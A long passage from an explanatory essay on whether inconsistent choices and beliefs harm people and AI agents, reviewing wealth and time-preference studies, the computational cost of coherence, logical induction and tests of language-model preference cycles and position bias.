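The last row shows that a customer's supermarket score in one pair of years poorly predicts her score in another pair, even for the same kinds of food. Much of the score must therefore reflect chance or temporary circumstances. For example, customers' tastes in spring differed from those in autumn and winter, and they made different choices when food was discounted. Because the score is so unstable, it can't correlate strongly with anything else.

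We can estimate whether this instability explains why the supermarket and gambling scores don't correlate. Suppose the supermarket score correlates at 0.15 with itself over time, and the gambling score would correlate at 0.41 with a repeat. If both scores measured exactly the same trait, they should correlate with each other at about √(0.15 × 0.41), or 0.25. With 1,055 people, Chen and colleagues would almost certainly have detected that. If the scores measured two traits with a true correlation of only 0.2, they should correlate at about 0.05, which a study of this size would miss more often than not. The results are therefore strong evidence against a single trait, but the scores could still share a small common element.

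The agreement between laboratory tasks may also exaggerate how much people's consistency carries over from one kind of decision to another. About a quarter of participants in the second experiment tended to pick options near the middle when the two prices were similar. Of those who did this with gambles, 45% also did it when sharing money, compared with 20% of the others. Participants who apply the same simple rule on two similar screens may score well on both without being good at decisions in general.

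The people who were more consistent also differed between settings. Supermarket scores were about 0.024 higher for every ten extra days a month that a person shopped. In the gambling task, income and education had no clear relationship with the efficiency index, unlike in the Netherlands.

These findings make it hard to give a single estimate of what inconsistency costs people. The 18% difference in wealth applies to people who scored low on one kind of task, and people whose grocery purchases are inconsistent may not lose the same amount. The Dutch task might still measure something that matters for big financial decisions, such as whether to buy a home, even if it is unrelated to how people choose between meat and vegetables.

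### When inconsistent people earned more

Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010), in *Inconsistency Pays?*, reported the opposite of the Dutch result. They asked 881 people in Canada 40 questions about when to receive money and 32 about gambles. One set of five questions offered a choice between $65 today and $68.25, $78, $97.50, $130 or $195 in a year. Other sets shortened the wait to a month, or delayed both payments by a day, a month or a year. A participant counted as time-inconsistent if delaying both payments changed any of her answers, and 758 of the 881 were inconsistent.

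The researchers then added up the value of everything each participant had chosen, discounting future payments at 5% a year and valuing gambles at their average payout. Time-inconsistent participants had totals averaging $213 more than those of consistent participants. Participants whose choices violated expected utility theory averaged $112 more than those whose choices didn't. These differences are large compared with the $1,159 gap between the highest and lowest totals, but they are calculated from answers to the experiment's questions, so they don't show who earns more in life.

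Most of the $213 seems to be a reward for patience. Time-inconsistent participants gained $199 of it on the questions about time, where the scoring favours anyone who waits. Someone who always takes $65 today gets $325 from the five questions above, while someone who always waits gets about $542 in today's money. Both are perfectly consistent if each sticks to the same choice in every other set of questions.

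Suppose someone always waits in the set where the earlier payment is a year away and the later one is two years away, but never waits in the other sets. She is time-inconsistent and comes out about $206 ahead of the person who never waits. But she would have done much better by waiting every time, which would also have made her consistent.

The answers fit this explanation. Berg and colleagues compared two sets of questions in which the later payment came a month after the earlier one. The earlier payment was due today in one set and in a year in the other. The 302 people who gave the same answers in both sets were often impatient, and 36% of them never waited. Of the 579 who changed their answers, 28% never waited when the earlier payment was due today. When it was a year away, only 11% never waited and 42% always did.

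Berg and colleagues attribute the consistent participants' low totals to most of them being consistently impatient or consistently cautious. They controlled for risk-taking, income, success at school and other characteristics, but the controls they list don't include patience. Greater risk-taking explains part of the advantage of people who violated expected utility theory. Their advantage fell from $112 to $56 once Berg and colleagues controlled for it.

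Time-inconsistent participants also did about $14 better on the gambles, which Berg and colleagues take as a sign that inconsistency has benefits beyond choices about time. But people who never wait count as consistent, and they may also tend to avoid risk, which would lower consistent people's totals on both kinds of question.

It is also unclear whether the impatient participants lost anything by their own standards. Someone who urgently needs $65 today may be right to turn down $78 in a year. But if she could borrow $65 at 20% interest, turning down $195 in a year to get $65 today leaves her $117 worse off, because she could have repaid the loan with $78 of the $195.

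About six months later, 156 participants answered all 72 questions again. Berg and colleagues report that between 31 and 72 of each person's answers changed, with a median of 57.5. These numbers seem too high, since someone who tossed a coin each time would change only about 36 answers, so they may be counts of the answers that stayed the same. Either way, calculated earnings were highest near the middle of the range, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant after controls for risk and the other kinds of inconsistency.

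Berg and colleagues argue more convincingly that consistency is a poor goal in itself. In their example, someone who spends her whole pay cheque on a party every payday is perfectly consistent. If she starts saving, her choices become inconsistent over time, but she will probably be better off.

### Consistent beliefs and accurate ones

Coherent beliefs can be badly wrong, like those of the forecaster who expected rain on nine days in ten when it fell on only one in ten. Beliefs about medical tests can also be coherent but wrong. Suppose 3% of men tested for a disease have it, and the test detects 80% of cases but also gives a positive result to 10% of healthy men. Of every 1,000 men tested, 24 have the disease and test positive, and 97 are healthy and test positive. A man who tests positive therefore has a 24 in 121 chance of having the disease, or about 20%.

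| | Men with the disease | Cases detected | Healthy men who test positive | Chance of disease after a positive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 3% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Ann's beliefs | 30% | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| Ben's beliefs | 3% | 80% | 10% | 30% |

Ann's four beliefs are consistent, because 77% follows from her other figures. Ben's are inconsistent, but he is much closer to the truth.

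Nathan Berg, Guido Biele and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 125 academics, almost all of them economists, for estimates about prostate cancer screening. Arkes and colleagues report that the three researchers checked whether each person's estimates were consistent with one another and how well they matched the scientific evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

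This is good evidence against a strong link in this group. But the study had only 125 people, so the true correlation could be as large as about 0.18 in either direction. The participants were also similar in education and profession, which makes a correlation harder to find. And people need more than accurate beliefs to make good decisions about their health.

Inaccurate beliefs can do great harm even when they are coherent. Arkes and colleagues give the example of Thabo Mbeki's government in South Africa, which doubted that HIV causes AIDS. Its doubts delayed treatment, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths.

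### What else could explain the differences

Intelligence could make people both more consistent and richer. Berg and colleagues cite a study of trainee truck drivers in which those with below-average cognitive skills were more likely to quit before they had earned back the cost of their training. In another study they cite, people with better cognitive skills made somewhat fewer inconsistent choices, though even very able people often made them.

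In the Netherlands, each extra correct answer on a three-question reasoning test was associated with about 12% more wealth. Controlling for test scores reduced the wealth difference associated with consistency only from 18% to 16%. But only 467 of the 1,182 participants had taken the test, and three questions measure intelligence only roughly, so this control can have removed only part of the effect of intelligence.

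Intelligence may also protect people from some mistakes more than from others. In the Chinese experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were better at avoiding dominated choices but were not clearly more consistent.

Psychologists measure decision-making competence by testing people on a range of problems. According to Arkes and colleagues, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff found in 2005 that people who did badly on a set of these problems also tended to take certain harmful risks. Parker and Fischhoff didn't test whether incoherence itself made outcomes worse. A person's overall score can be low for several reasons, so we can't tell from a link with harmful behaviour which skill that person would need to improve.

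Inattention during the experiment could also explain the wealth difference, because people who click through a survey carelessly will score badly and may also be careless with their money. But Dutch participants who took longer over their choices were not more consistent. Controlling for response times left the wealth difference almost unchanged, as did controlling for conscientiousness. These results count against simple haste, though a slow participant may still have been distracted.

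Poverty could also cause inconsistency. Someone worried about paying the rent may find it hard to concentrate on dividing points between accounts. Controlling for income only partly solves this problem, because households with the same income can have very different savings. Choi and colleagues couldn't compare households with equal wealth either, because they were trying to explain wealth. Testing the same people just before and after payday would show whether a temporary shortage of money affects their scores, but not whether years of poverty do.

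A stronger test would be to make people more consistent and follow what happens to them. In a 2018 study that Chen and colleagues cite, researchers used consistency scores to evaluate an education programme. But education gives people many other advantages, so if it made them both richer and more consistent, we still wouldn't know whether consistency had contributed to their wealth.

Practicing the task would be a more specific way to change consistency, but it might change only the score. In the Chinese experiment, the average efficiency index rose from 0.967 in the first half of the gambling task to 0.981 in the second. It is very unlikely that this made anyone noticeably better at managing money.

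### Doing well despite inconsistency

Many people are inconsistent and still do well. Most of the Canadian participants changed their answers when the dates moved, and the 125 academics had successful careers even though many of their beliefs about cancer screening were inconsistent. Berg and colleagues cite a study by Sarah Jacobson and Ragan Petrie in which 55% of 181 people were time-inconsistent, but this didn't correlate with their financial decisions outside the experiment.

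One reason may be that inconsistent people take precautions. In a study by Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin, time-inconsistent bank customers were especially likely to take up savings products that restricted their future choices, even though these paid the same interest as ordinary ones. If the restrictions work, such customers may save as much as consistent people do. But they may not be able to use the money in an emergency.

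Berg and colleagues give the example of men who have a vasectomy and later pay to reverse it. About 500,000 American men have a vasectomy each year, and nearly 10% later decide to have it reversed, which costs $5,000 to $15,000 and often fails. Berg and colleagues argue that men who can afford this are hardly economic failures.

Some of these men may have been consistent all along. A man who remarries and wants children with his new wife may have made the right decision both times. But if he misjudged what he would want later, he has paid for two operations to end up, at best, where he started, which is a loss even if he can afford it. The example also leaves out men who want a reversal and can't pay for it. To estimate how much inconsistency harms successful people, we would need to compare them with more consistent people who had the same advantages.

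## What does it cost to be consistent?

An agent has to find an inconsistency before it can remove it, and the search may take more time and computation than removing the inconsistency is worth. Some searches are easy, and a laptop can do them almost instantly. Suppose an agent has a strict preference between every two of 150 options, which makes 150 × 149 / 2, or 11,175 preferences. To test them for cycles, it can count how many other options each one beats. If the preferences are consistent, the best option beats 149 others, the next best beats 148, and so on down to 0. If two options have the same count, the preferences contain a cycle.

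Beliefs are harder to check for consistency. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone who knows 150 people and has 20 beliefs about each of them. Her 3,000 beliefs form 4,498,500 pairs. They calculate that checking one pair a second, eight hours a day, would take over six years, but it would take about 156 days. They also say the number of pairs grows exponentially, but it grows quadratically, so doubling the number of beliefs roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

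An agent can't find every contradiction by checking its beliefs in pairs. For example, any two of the beliefs "Ann or Ben is at home", "Ann is out" and "Ben is out" can be true together, but all three can't. To be sure that a set of beliefs contains no such contradiction, an agent may have to go through every combination of true and false. With n beliefs, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs but up to 2ⁿ combinations.

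| Beliefs | Pairs | Combinations of true and false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | about 1 million |
| 150 | 11,175 | about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ |

A computer that tested a billion combinations a second would need about 4.5 × 10²⁸ years for the last row.

### Problems with no known shortcut

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as n² or n³. Nobody has found such a method for deciding whether any given set of logical statements can all be true, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. A problem is NP-hard if such a method for solving it would also give us one for deciding whether the statements can all be true.

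Several tasks that a coherent agent might have to perform are NP-hard:

- Exact inference. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which facts directly affect which others, with probabilities attached. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that working out exact probabilities from such a network is NP-hard, if the network can have any shape.
- Approximate inference. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard even to get within a fixed margin of error of the probability of one fact given some others. This also assumes that the network can have any shape.
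- Maximising expected utility. Economists often say that people don't need to do the calculations as long as they act as if they did. Iris van Rooij and her colleagues argued in 2018 that this doesn't avoid the difficulty, because any process that reliably produces the right choices has solved the problem somehow. The argument assumes that brains can't solve NP-hard problems quickly, and that people have to choose correctly in every case the theory covers.

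Arkes and colleagues cite the first two results as being about checking beliefs for consistency. But the probabilities in a Bayesian network are coherent from the start, and the hard part is working out what they imply. So an agent could have a coherent model of the world and still not know what odds to accept on a particular bet. If it guesses, its odds may be inconsistent with the rest of its beliefs.

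### Why the worst case may not matter

An NP-hard problem can still be easy most of the time, because the label describes the hardest cases. For example, finding the shortest tour of a set of cities is NP-hard, and 50 cities allow about 3 × 10⁶² tours. Yet a good program can usually find the shortest one in under a second, because it rules out huge numbers of tours at once. In 2006, researchers found a tour of 85,900 points and proved that no other was shorter.

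It is hard to say how often agents meet the difficult cases. A 1993 review by Eugene Lawler and colleagues classed 84% of scheduling problems as intractable and 9% as tractable. But these are percentages of problem types, and an airline may face an intractable type every day yet rarely meet a case its software can't handle.

An agent can also simplify its model of the world. If it sorts 150 facts into 15 unrelated groups of ten, each group has only 1,024 combinations, so the agent has 15,360 to check instead of 1.4 × 10⁴⁵. Inference in a Bayesian network also becomes quick if each fact depends directly on only one other. But if facts in different groups are related, the agent will miss contradictions between them.

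Finally, these results describe how the work grows as problems get larger. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, points out that they imply nothing about what an agent can choose from any one menu, since it could have memorised the right answer. So they can't prove that a particular agent is unable to be coherent in the situations it meets. A tractable problem may also be far too hard in practice. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as tractable, but it needs about 10³⁰ steps when n is only 2.

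### Coherent, fast and good: pick two

Camara's main results concern agents who make many decisions at once. An agent facing 30 decisions, each between two gambles, has to read descriptions of only 60 gambles, but it can combine them in about a billion ways. The outcomes of the gambles may be linked, so the best choice in one decision can depend on all the others.

Camara first considers agents that treat the decisions symmetrically, like an investor who doesn't care which of her assets an extra dollar comes from. If P ≠ NP, such an agent can maximise expected utility tractably only if its utility is a sum of separate amounts, one for each decision. It can then make each decision separately, which is called narrow bracketing. This is a severe restriction, because an investor who cares only about her total income would have to be indifferent to risk, valuing a 50% chance of $100 the same as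 $50 for sure.

Without symmetry, and under a stronger conjecture, Camara finds that the agent can take some links between decisions into account. In one example, a consumer chooses where to live and which sunscreen and winter coat to buy. The sunscreen and the coat both depend on the location but not on each other, so she can find the best of each for every location and then choose the location. With ten such purchases, five options for each, and ten locations, she would have to consider 500 options instead of 98 million combinations.

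Many aims don't split up like this. Suppose a town wants the best chance of handling its next emergency, which is equally likely to be any of 100. Each of its ten departments can buy either general or special equipment. General equipment handles the same 11 emergencies, whichever department buys it. Each department's special equipment handles ten emergencies that no other department's special equipment can.

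| How the town decides | Emergencies it can handle |
|---|---|
| Each department buys what handles the most emergencies on its own | 11 |
| Each department in turn buys what adds the most to earlier purchases | At least 90 |
| Every department buys special equipment | 100 |

The first method is fast, and its choices fit a utility function, but not one that reflects what the town wants. With more departments, it could achieve an even smaller fraction of the best result. The second method is also fast, and in problems of this kind it always achieves at least half of the best result, but no utility function fits all its choices. If it arrives at a plan that handles 91 emergencies, the town would still choose the plan that handles 100 if offered both.

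Camara proves a general version of this and calls it the choice trilemma. For many aims, an agent has to give up coherence, speed or good results. No tractable method that satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible payoff for these aims, but some tractable methods that violate the axioms can guarantee a half or two thirds of it.

The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't measure how much a typical agent would lose by being coherent. It does show that incoherence can be a sign of a good method. The town's incoherence is also hard to exploit. A consultant could charge for showing it the better plan, but the town would gain from the deal.

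In *Tractable Choice*, Camara proposes that economists should require the choices in their models to be tractable as well as rational. Narrow bracketing is common, and it fitted far more subjects than broad bracketing did in the experiments in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020). But computational difficulty can't fully explain it, because people also bracket narrowly when they have only four combinations to compare.

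Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman reached a seemingly opposite result about consumers. According to Camara, they showed that if any preferences can explain a finite set of purchases, some tractable preferences can explain them too. On this view, computational limits don't rule out any purchases we could observe.

The two results are compatible. A shopping record contains a limited number of choices, while Camara's agent must be able to choose from every possible menu, including menus of linked gambles. So a household whose 26 monthly baskets satisfy GARP may never have solved a hard problem. Its true preferences could still be more complicated than the simple ones that fit its purchases, and it might buy better food if it could work out which foods best satisfy those true preferences.

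### Trading coherence for accuracy

Someone with little time may have to choose between a coherent rule and a good one. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, the philosopher David Thorstad illustrates this with three cars. Car A costs $19,000 and has a safety rating of four stars, car B costs $18,600 and has two and a half stars, and car C costs $17,800 and has one star.

A buyer who always takes the cheaper car is consistent, but she ignores large differences in safety. She could instead take the safer car when the prices differ by less than $1,000 and the cheaper car otherwise. She would then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is a cycle. Thorstad argues that the second rule is still better. We can check this by supposing that each safety star is worth $500 to her.

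| Cars on offer | Take the cheaper car | Ignore price gaps under $1,000 | Count each star as $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | B, losing $350 | A | A |
| B or C | C | B, losing $50 | C |
| C or A | C, losing $300 | C, losing $300 | A |

Over the three choices, one consistent rule loses $650 and the cyclic rule loses $350, but the rule in the last column is also consistent and loses nothing. With only three cars and two features, applying that rule is hardly more work than applying the others. So the example shows that an incoherent rule can beat a particular coherent one, not that coherence makes choices worse.

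Thorstad replies that agents often can't consider everything relevant. With 30 cars and 20 features, the buyer would have to look up 600 facts and decide how much each feature matters. The cyclic rule saves her effort because she checks safety only when prices are close. This selective attention also creates the cycle, because she considers safety in two of the comparisons and ignores it in the third.

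The full paper, *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, suggests that the trade-off may also be common because people use different methods on different occasions. Suppose a shopper compares two cereals carefully and picks the muesli. She then buys it every week without thinking, while the boxes shrink and the price rises. After a year she compares them again and switches to granola. Neither cereal has changed since the week before, so her last two choices are inconsistent. She could avoid this by applying one quick rule every week, such as buying the highest-quality cereal, but then she would keep buying the muesli.

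Judgements can form cycles in the same way. One quick way to guess which of two cities is larger is to check the best clue first, such as which is the capital, and choose the city favoured by the first clue that separates them. A single misleading clue is less likely to decide the answer if you wait until one city is ahead by two clues. But waiting for a two-clue lead can imply that A is larger than B, B than C, and C than A. At least one of those judgements must be false, so the method is worthwhile only if it makes fewer errors overall. Thorstad expects that it often would but doesn't test this.

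Thorstad says measuring the trade-off across a lifetime of judgements would be extremely difficult, so he argues from examples. He also notes that researchers have found incoherence more often in humans than in other animals, and have found no credible cases in plants. We would expect this if complicated thinking made incoherence more likely. But even worms seem to have preference cycles, and researchers have probably looked much harder for incoherence in humans.

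### The case for being nearly coherent

Julia Staffel, partly in work with Glauber De Bona, has argued that agents who can't be fully coherent still have reason to become more coherent. According to *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, one of their results is that if an agent moves its degrees of belief in a straight line towards the nearest coherent ones, then on a range of reasonable measures its beliefs become more accurate whatever turns out to be true.

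If someone believes to degree 0.5 that it will rain and to degree 0.6 that it won't, the nearest coherent beliefs are 0.45 and 0.55. We can measure the person's error by squaring the gap between each belief and the truth, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and adding the squares.

| Belief in rain | Belief in no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
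| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6100 | 0.4100 |
| 0.475 | 0.575 | 0.6063 | 0.4063 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.6050 | 0.4050 |

She becomes more accurate in both cases, and the first half of the correction brings three quarters of the improvement.

The improvement is small, though. If it rains on one day in ten, becoming coherent lowers her average error from 0.430 to 0.425. Looking up how often it rains and setting her degree of belief in rain to 0.1 would lower it from 0.430 to 0.180, an improvement 50 times as large. If she has an hour to spend on her forecasts, she should spend nearly all of it on weather records. But she can become coherent by subtracting 0.05 from two numbers, which takes a few seconds, so she can do both.

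Thorstad accepts the theorem but replies that it compares finished beliefs and leaves out how the agent arrives at them. To become more coherent, an agent may have to change how it thinks, which may make its beliefs less accurate. If the agent has many connected beliefs, finding the nearest coherent set can also be as hard as the problems described earlier.

So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The theorem gives an agent a good reason to correct its beliefs after forming them if it can do so easily, but not to replace a good method with a worse but more coherent one.

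### Beliefs that nobody can exploit for ever

Even a brilliant mathematician is incoherent by the usual standard of probability theory, which requires that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 should then also be certain about the digit, even without calculating it.

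*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker standard that allows for the time it takes to think. Each day, an agent posts prices for shares in logical statements and trades with others at those prices. A share pays $1 if its statement is true. The time a trader takes to decide on its trades can grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of days so far. A trader exploits the agent if the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not.

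Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 by then. The trader then makes 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the agent. An agent meets Garrabrant and colleagues' standard, the logical induction criterion, if no trader with limited computing power can exploit it.

This is much weaker than ruling out every Dutch book. The agent can still be vulnerable to schemes that take too long to compute. It can also lose money, even $1 million, to an ordinary trader, as long as the trader's profit can't grow without limit.

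Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer could meet the standard. Their algorithm considers more traders each day, gives each one a budget, and combines their trades. It then looks for prices at which the combined trades can make almost no money. Such prices exist because traders have to adjust their trades gradually as prices change. If they would buy at 40 cents and sell at 60, there is a price in between at which they do neither.

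In the long run, the agent's beliefs must settle and become fully coherent, because a price that kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 would let a trader buy low and sell high forever.

But the long run can be very long. To keep each trader within its budget, the algorithm has to check every combination of true and false that the agent hasn't yet ruled out, and the number of combinations can double with each new statement. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also doesn't select which statements to process, so it may spend its time on ones that don't affect any decision.

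They show that nobody can even calculate in general how long the agent will need. Suppose a computer could calculate a deadline by which the agent would come within any chosen distance of certainty about any provable statement. The agent never approaches certainty about a statement that isn't provable, so it would eventually miss one of the deadlines calculated for that statement. We could then tell whether a given statement was provable by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time. But logicians have shown that no computer can do this for theories that can describe ordinary computation.

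The standard is still useful for thinking about how much coherence an agent needs. Traders can't exploit an inconsistency that none of them has time to find. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the limit on the traders' computing power is adjustable. An agent that has to resist only simpler traders needs less computation but will notice fewer patterns.

### When to stop

Some inconsistencies cost more to remove than they could ever save. MacIver (2018) describes a preference cycle of this kind, which we can retell with school timetables. Someone is choosing between three offers:

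- $10 for sure.
- $20 if the timetable attached to the offer has no clashes.
- $21 if the school could have any timetable without clashes.

She prefers the third offer to the second, because it pays more whenever the second pays. If she has to choose between the first two, she can check the attached timetable in a minute. It has no clashes, so she takes the $20. But if she has to choose between the first and third, she has no timetable to check. Finding one could take weeks, and she doubts one exists, so she takes the $10.

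Her preferences form a cycle, but she shouldn't spend weeks removing it to gain $11. Once she has seen the timetable, she only has to remember it to remove the cycle.

This suggests that an agent should keep repairing an inconsistency only while the next repair is expected to save more than it takes to find and make. The farmer who splits her inputs 60/40 on one field and 40/60 on the other wastes about 4 of the 200 units she uses each season. Moving to 55/45 and 45/55 would reduce the waste to about 1. If each half of the correction takes work worth 2 units and lasts for one season, the first half is worth making because it saves about 3 units, but the second is not, because it would save only about 1.

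| Correction | Saving | Cost of the work | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To 55 and 45 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| To 50 and 50 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

She should stop halfway, because the second half of the correction would cost 2 units and save only 1. If the work lasted ten seasons, the second half would save 10 units, and she should become fully consistent.

She also has to find the error. Suppose a check of her fields costs 3 units and has a one in four chance of revealing an error like this. If a correction lasts only one season, the check is worth a quarter of 1 unit, so she should skip it. If a correction lasts ten seasons, fixing the error completely would gain her 36 units, and the check is worth a quarter of that, or 9 units.

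Any harm a repair does to an agent's other choices counts against making it. The car buyer could get rid of her cycle by always taking the cheaper car, but this would add $300 to her losses, so the repair wouldn't be worth making even if it took no effort.

An agent can't calculate the value of every possible check, because that would require another long search. It can start with its most frequent or highest-stakes choices and stop when the last few checks have used more resources than they saved.

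## How inconsistent are today's AI systems, and does it hurt them?

Language models, the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots, are much easier to test for inconsistency than people are. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, in different words, and it won't get tired or remember its earlier answers. Many have done so since 2025, but they use the word "incoherent" to mean several different things.

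### Four meanings of "incoherent"

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to choose its paper supplier. People might call the agent incoherent for any of these reasons:

- Preference cycles: it picks supplier A over B, B over C, and C over A.
- Sensitivity to presentation: it picks A when A comes first on the list, and B when B comes first.
- Variation between runs: given exactly the same list ten times, it picks A seven times and B three times.
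- Deception: it picks C because C falsely promises free delivery.

Only preference cycles and sensitivity to presentation concern the structure of the agent's preferences. An agent with one stable ranking can still make random slips or believe a false advertisement, and an agent with cyclic preferences can still make the same choice every time it sees the same options. The company could reduce random slips by asking the agent ten times and taking the most common answer, and it could prevent some deception by checking suppliers' claims, but neither would remove a cycle.

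### Larger models have fewer cycles

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of whether models' preferences are consistent with one another, reported in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between two at a time. They usually asked each question ten times, swapped the order of the options, and combined the answers. Here, "prefers" means only that a model picks one outcome more often than the other.

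A model that chose at random between the outcomes in each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. The rate was below 1% in the largest models, and it was lower in models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility function to each model's choices, with random noise around the utility of each outcome. These functions predicted larger models' choices better. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

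A rate below 1% can still mean many cycles. The 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so a rate of 1% would give about 207,000 cycles. Three outcomes picked at random will also usually differ a lot in value, which makes a cycle unlikely, but an exploiter would search for cycles rather than pick at random.

The same study contains a sign of inconsistency over time. Models chose between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which the value of money falls steeply over the first months of delay and more slowly after that. The fit was better for larger models. An agent that always discounts this way changes its answers when both payments are delayed, as most of the Canadian participants did in the study by Berg and colleagues. Suppose the agent divides the value of any payment by 1 + 0.1n, where n is the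 delay in months.

| Choice | Value of $1,000 | Value of $1,500 six months later | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier payment due now | $1,000 | $938 | $1,000 |
| Earlier payment due in a year | $455 | $536 | $1,500 |

Mazeika and colleagues always compared a delayed sum with $1,000 now, so they didn't test whether the models really do this. But larger models could have fewer preference cycles among outcomes and still be inconsistent over time.

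Other researchers have found more cycles when models compare things of similar quality. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested models as judges of long answers to questions and found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These rates can't be compared directly with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because the judging study counts only triples in which the first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. Random choices would produce a cycle in half of those triples. If the answers came in random order, the three rates correspond to about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples.

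### One ranking or several?

Mazeika and colleagues treat the remaining cycles as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) dispute this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven openly available models every pair of items from each of four 50-item lists. The models had to choose the funnier joke, the larger US city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person that a runaway car should hit.

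Chawla and colleagues tested models against a strict form of transitivity. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. They measured how far models fell short of this on average, then simulated how large the shortfall would be if the choices came only from a single ranking and chance. To rule out sensitivity to presentation, they repeated the test with the wording and order of the options held fixed. In every such test, the models fell short by more than chance could explain.

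The table gives the typical excess in percentage points for an older and a newer model from two families.

| Task | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 3.6 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the car should hit | 8.6 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 8.6 |
| Jokes | 2.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| City populations | 2.4 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 0.02 |

The newer and larger model did better in five of the six comparisons, which broadly agrees with what Mazeika and colleagues found. It did much worse in the sixth, on moral choices, where there is no correct answer to keep its choices consistent.

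Chawla and colleagues' test is stricter than this dispute requires. Suppose someone always takes $20 over $10 but is unsure what a mystery box is worth. She might take $10 over the box 58% of the time and $20 over the box 66% of the time. She fails the test because 66% is less than the 100% of the time she takes $20 over $10, yet she has a single, sensible ranking. The utility functions that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allow for this, because they let some outcomes be noisier than others. So a model can fail the test and still fit a single utility function of that kind.

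Some of the failures are real cycles, which no single ranking can explain. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has several consistent rankings and picks one at random for each answer, which produces cycles as in Condorcet's voting paradox. Using several rankings often predicted held-out choices better than using one, especially for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a single ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, and that model still failed the test.

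On factual questions, the extra rankings look more like confusion. A version of DeepSeek-R1 put Denver 41st among the 50 cities in its main ranking, but third in rankings that accounted for about 41% of its answers. Denver is the 19th largest city in the country. Correcting the model's answers would take better information about Denver, not more consistent preferences.

If a model switches between rankings, a trader may not need a cycle in its preferences to exploit it. Suppose half of the model's answers rank A above B and half rank B above A, and it would always pay 1 unit to swap for whichever it ranks higher. A trader who keeps offering the item it lacks will sell a swap about every second time, so 20 offers would cost the model about 10 units. The model could prevent this by answering each offer several times and trading only if a clear majority of the answers favoured the swap.

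### When the order of the options matters

Many models also favour an option because of its position. In close calls, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whatever option A was, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference this way when they have to choose. As evidence, they show that utility functions predict choices much better if picking the same letter after the options are swapped counts as a tie.

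Averaging over both orders is a reasonable way to find out what a model tends to prefer, but a user normally asks once, with the options in one order, and acts on that answer. How much the user loses to position effects depends on how close the options have to be before position decides. A purchasing agent loses nothing if position decides only between identical offers. But if it picks the first offer on the list whenever two prices are within 2% of each other, a seller who gets the top spot can charge almost 2% more, or nearly $20 on a $1,000 order.

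Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured both kinds of inconsistency in twelve models. Each model chose between investments described by average return and risk, and had to answer with a single letter. The scores below run from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Rejects dominated options | Avoids cycles | Ignores position when options are identical | Ignores a worse third option |
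|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

All twelve models scored perfectly on rejecting dominated options, and most had few or no cycles. The low scores in the third column needn't be a concern because, as Buchanan and Foster point out, choosing by position costs nothing when the two investments are the same. The more important result is in the last column, where adding a clearly worse third investment changed how strongly models favoured one of the original two over the other. It rarely changed which one they preferred unless the two were close, but a seller could still try to win those close choices by adding a decoy.

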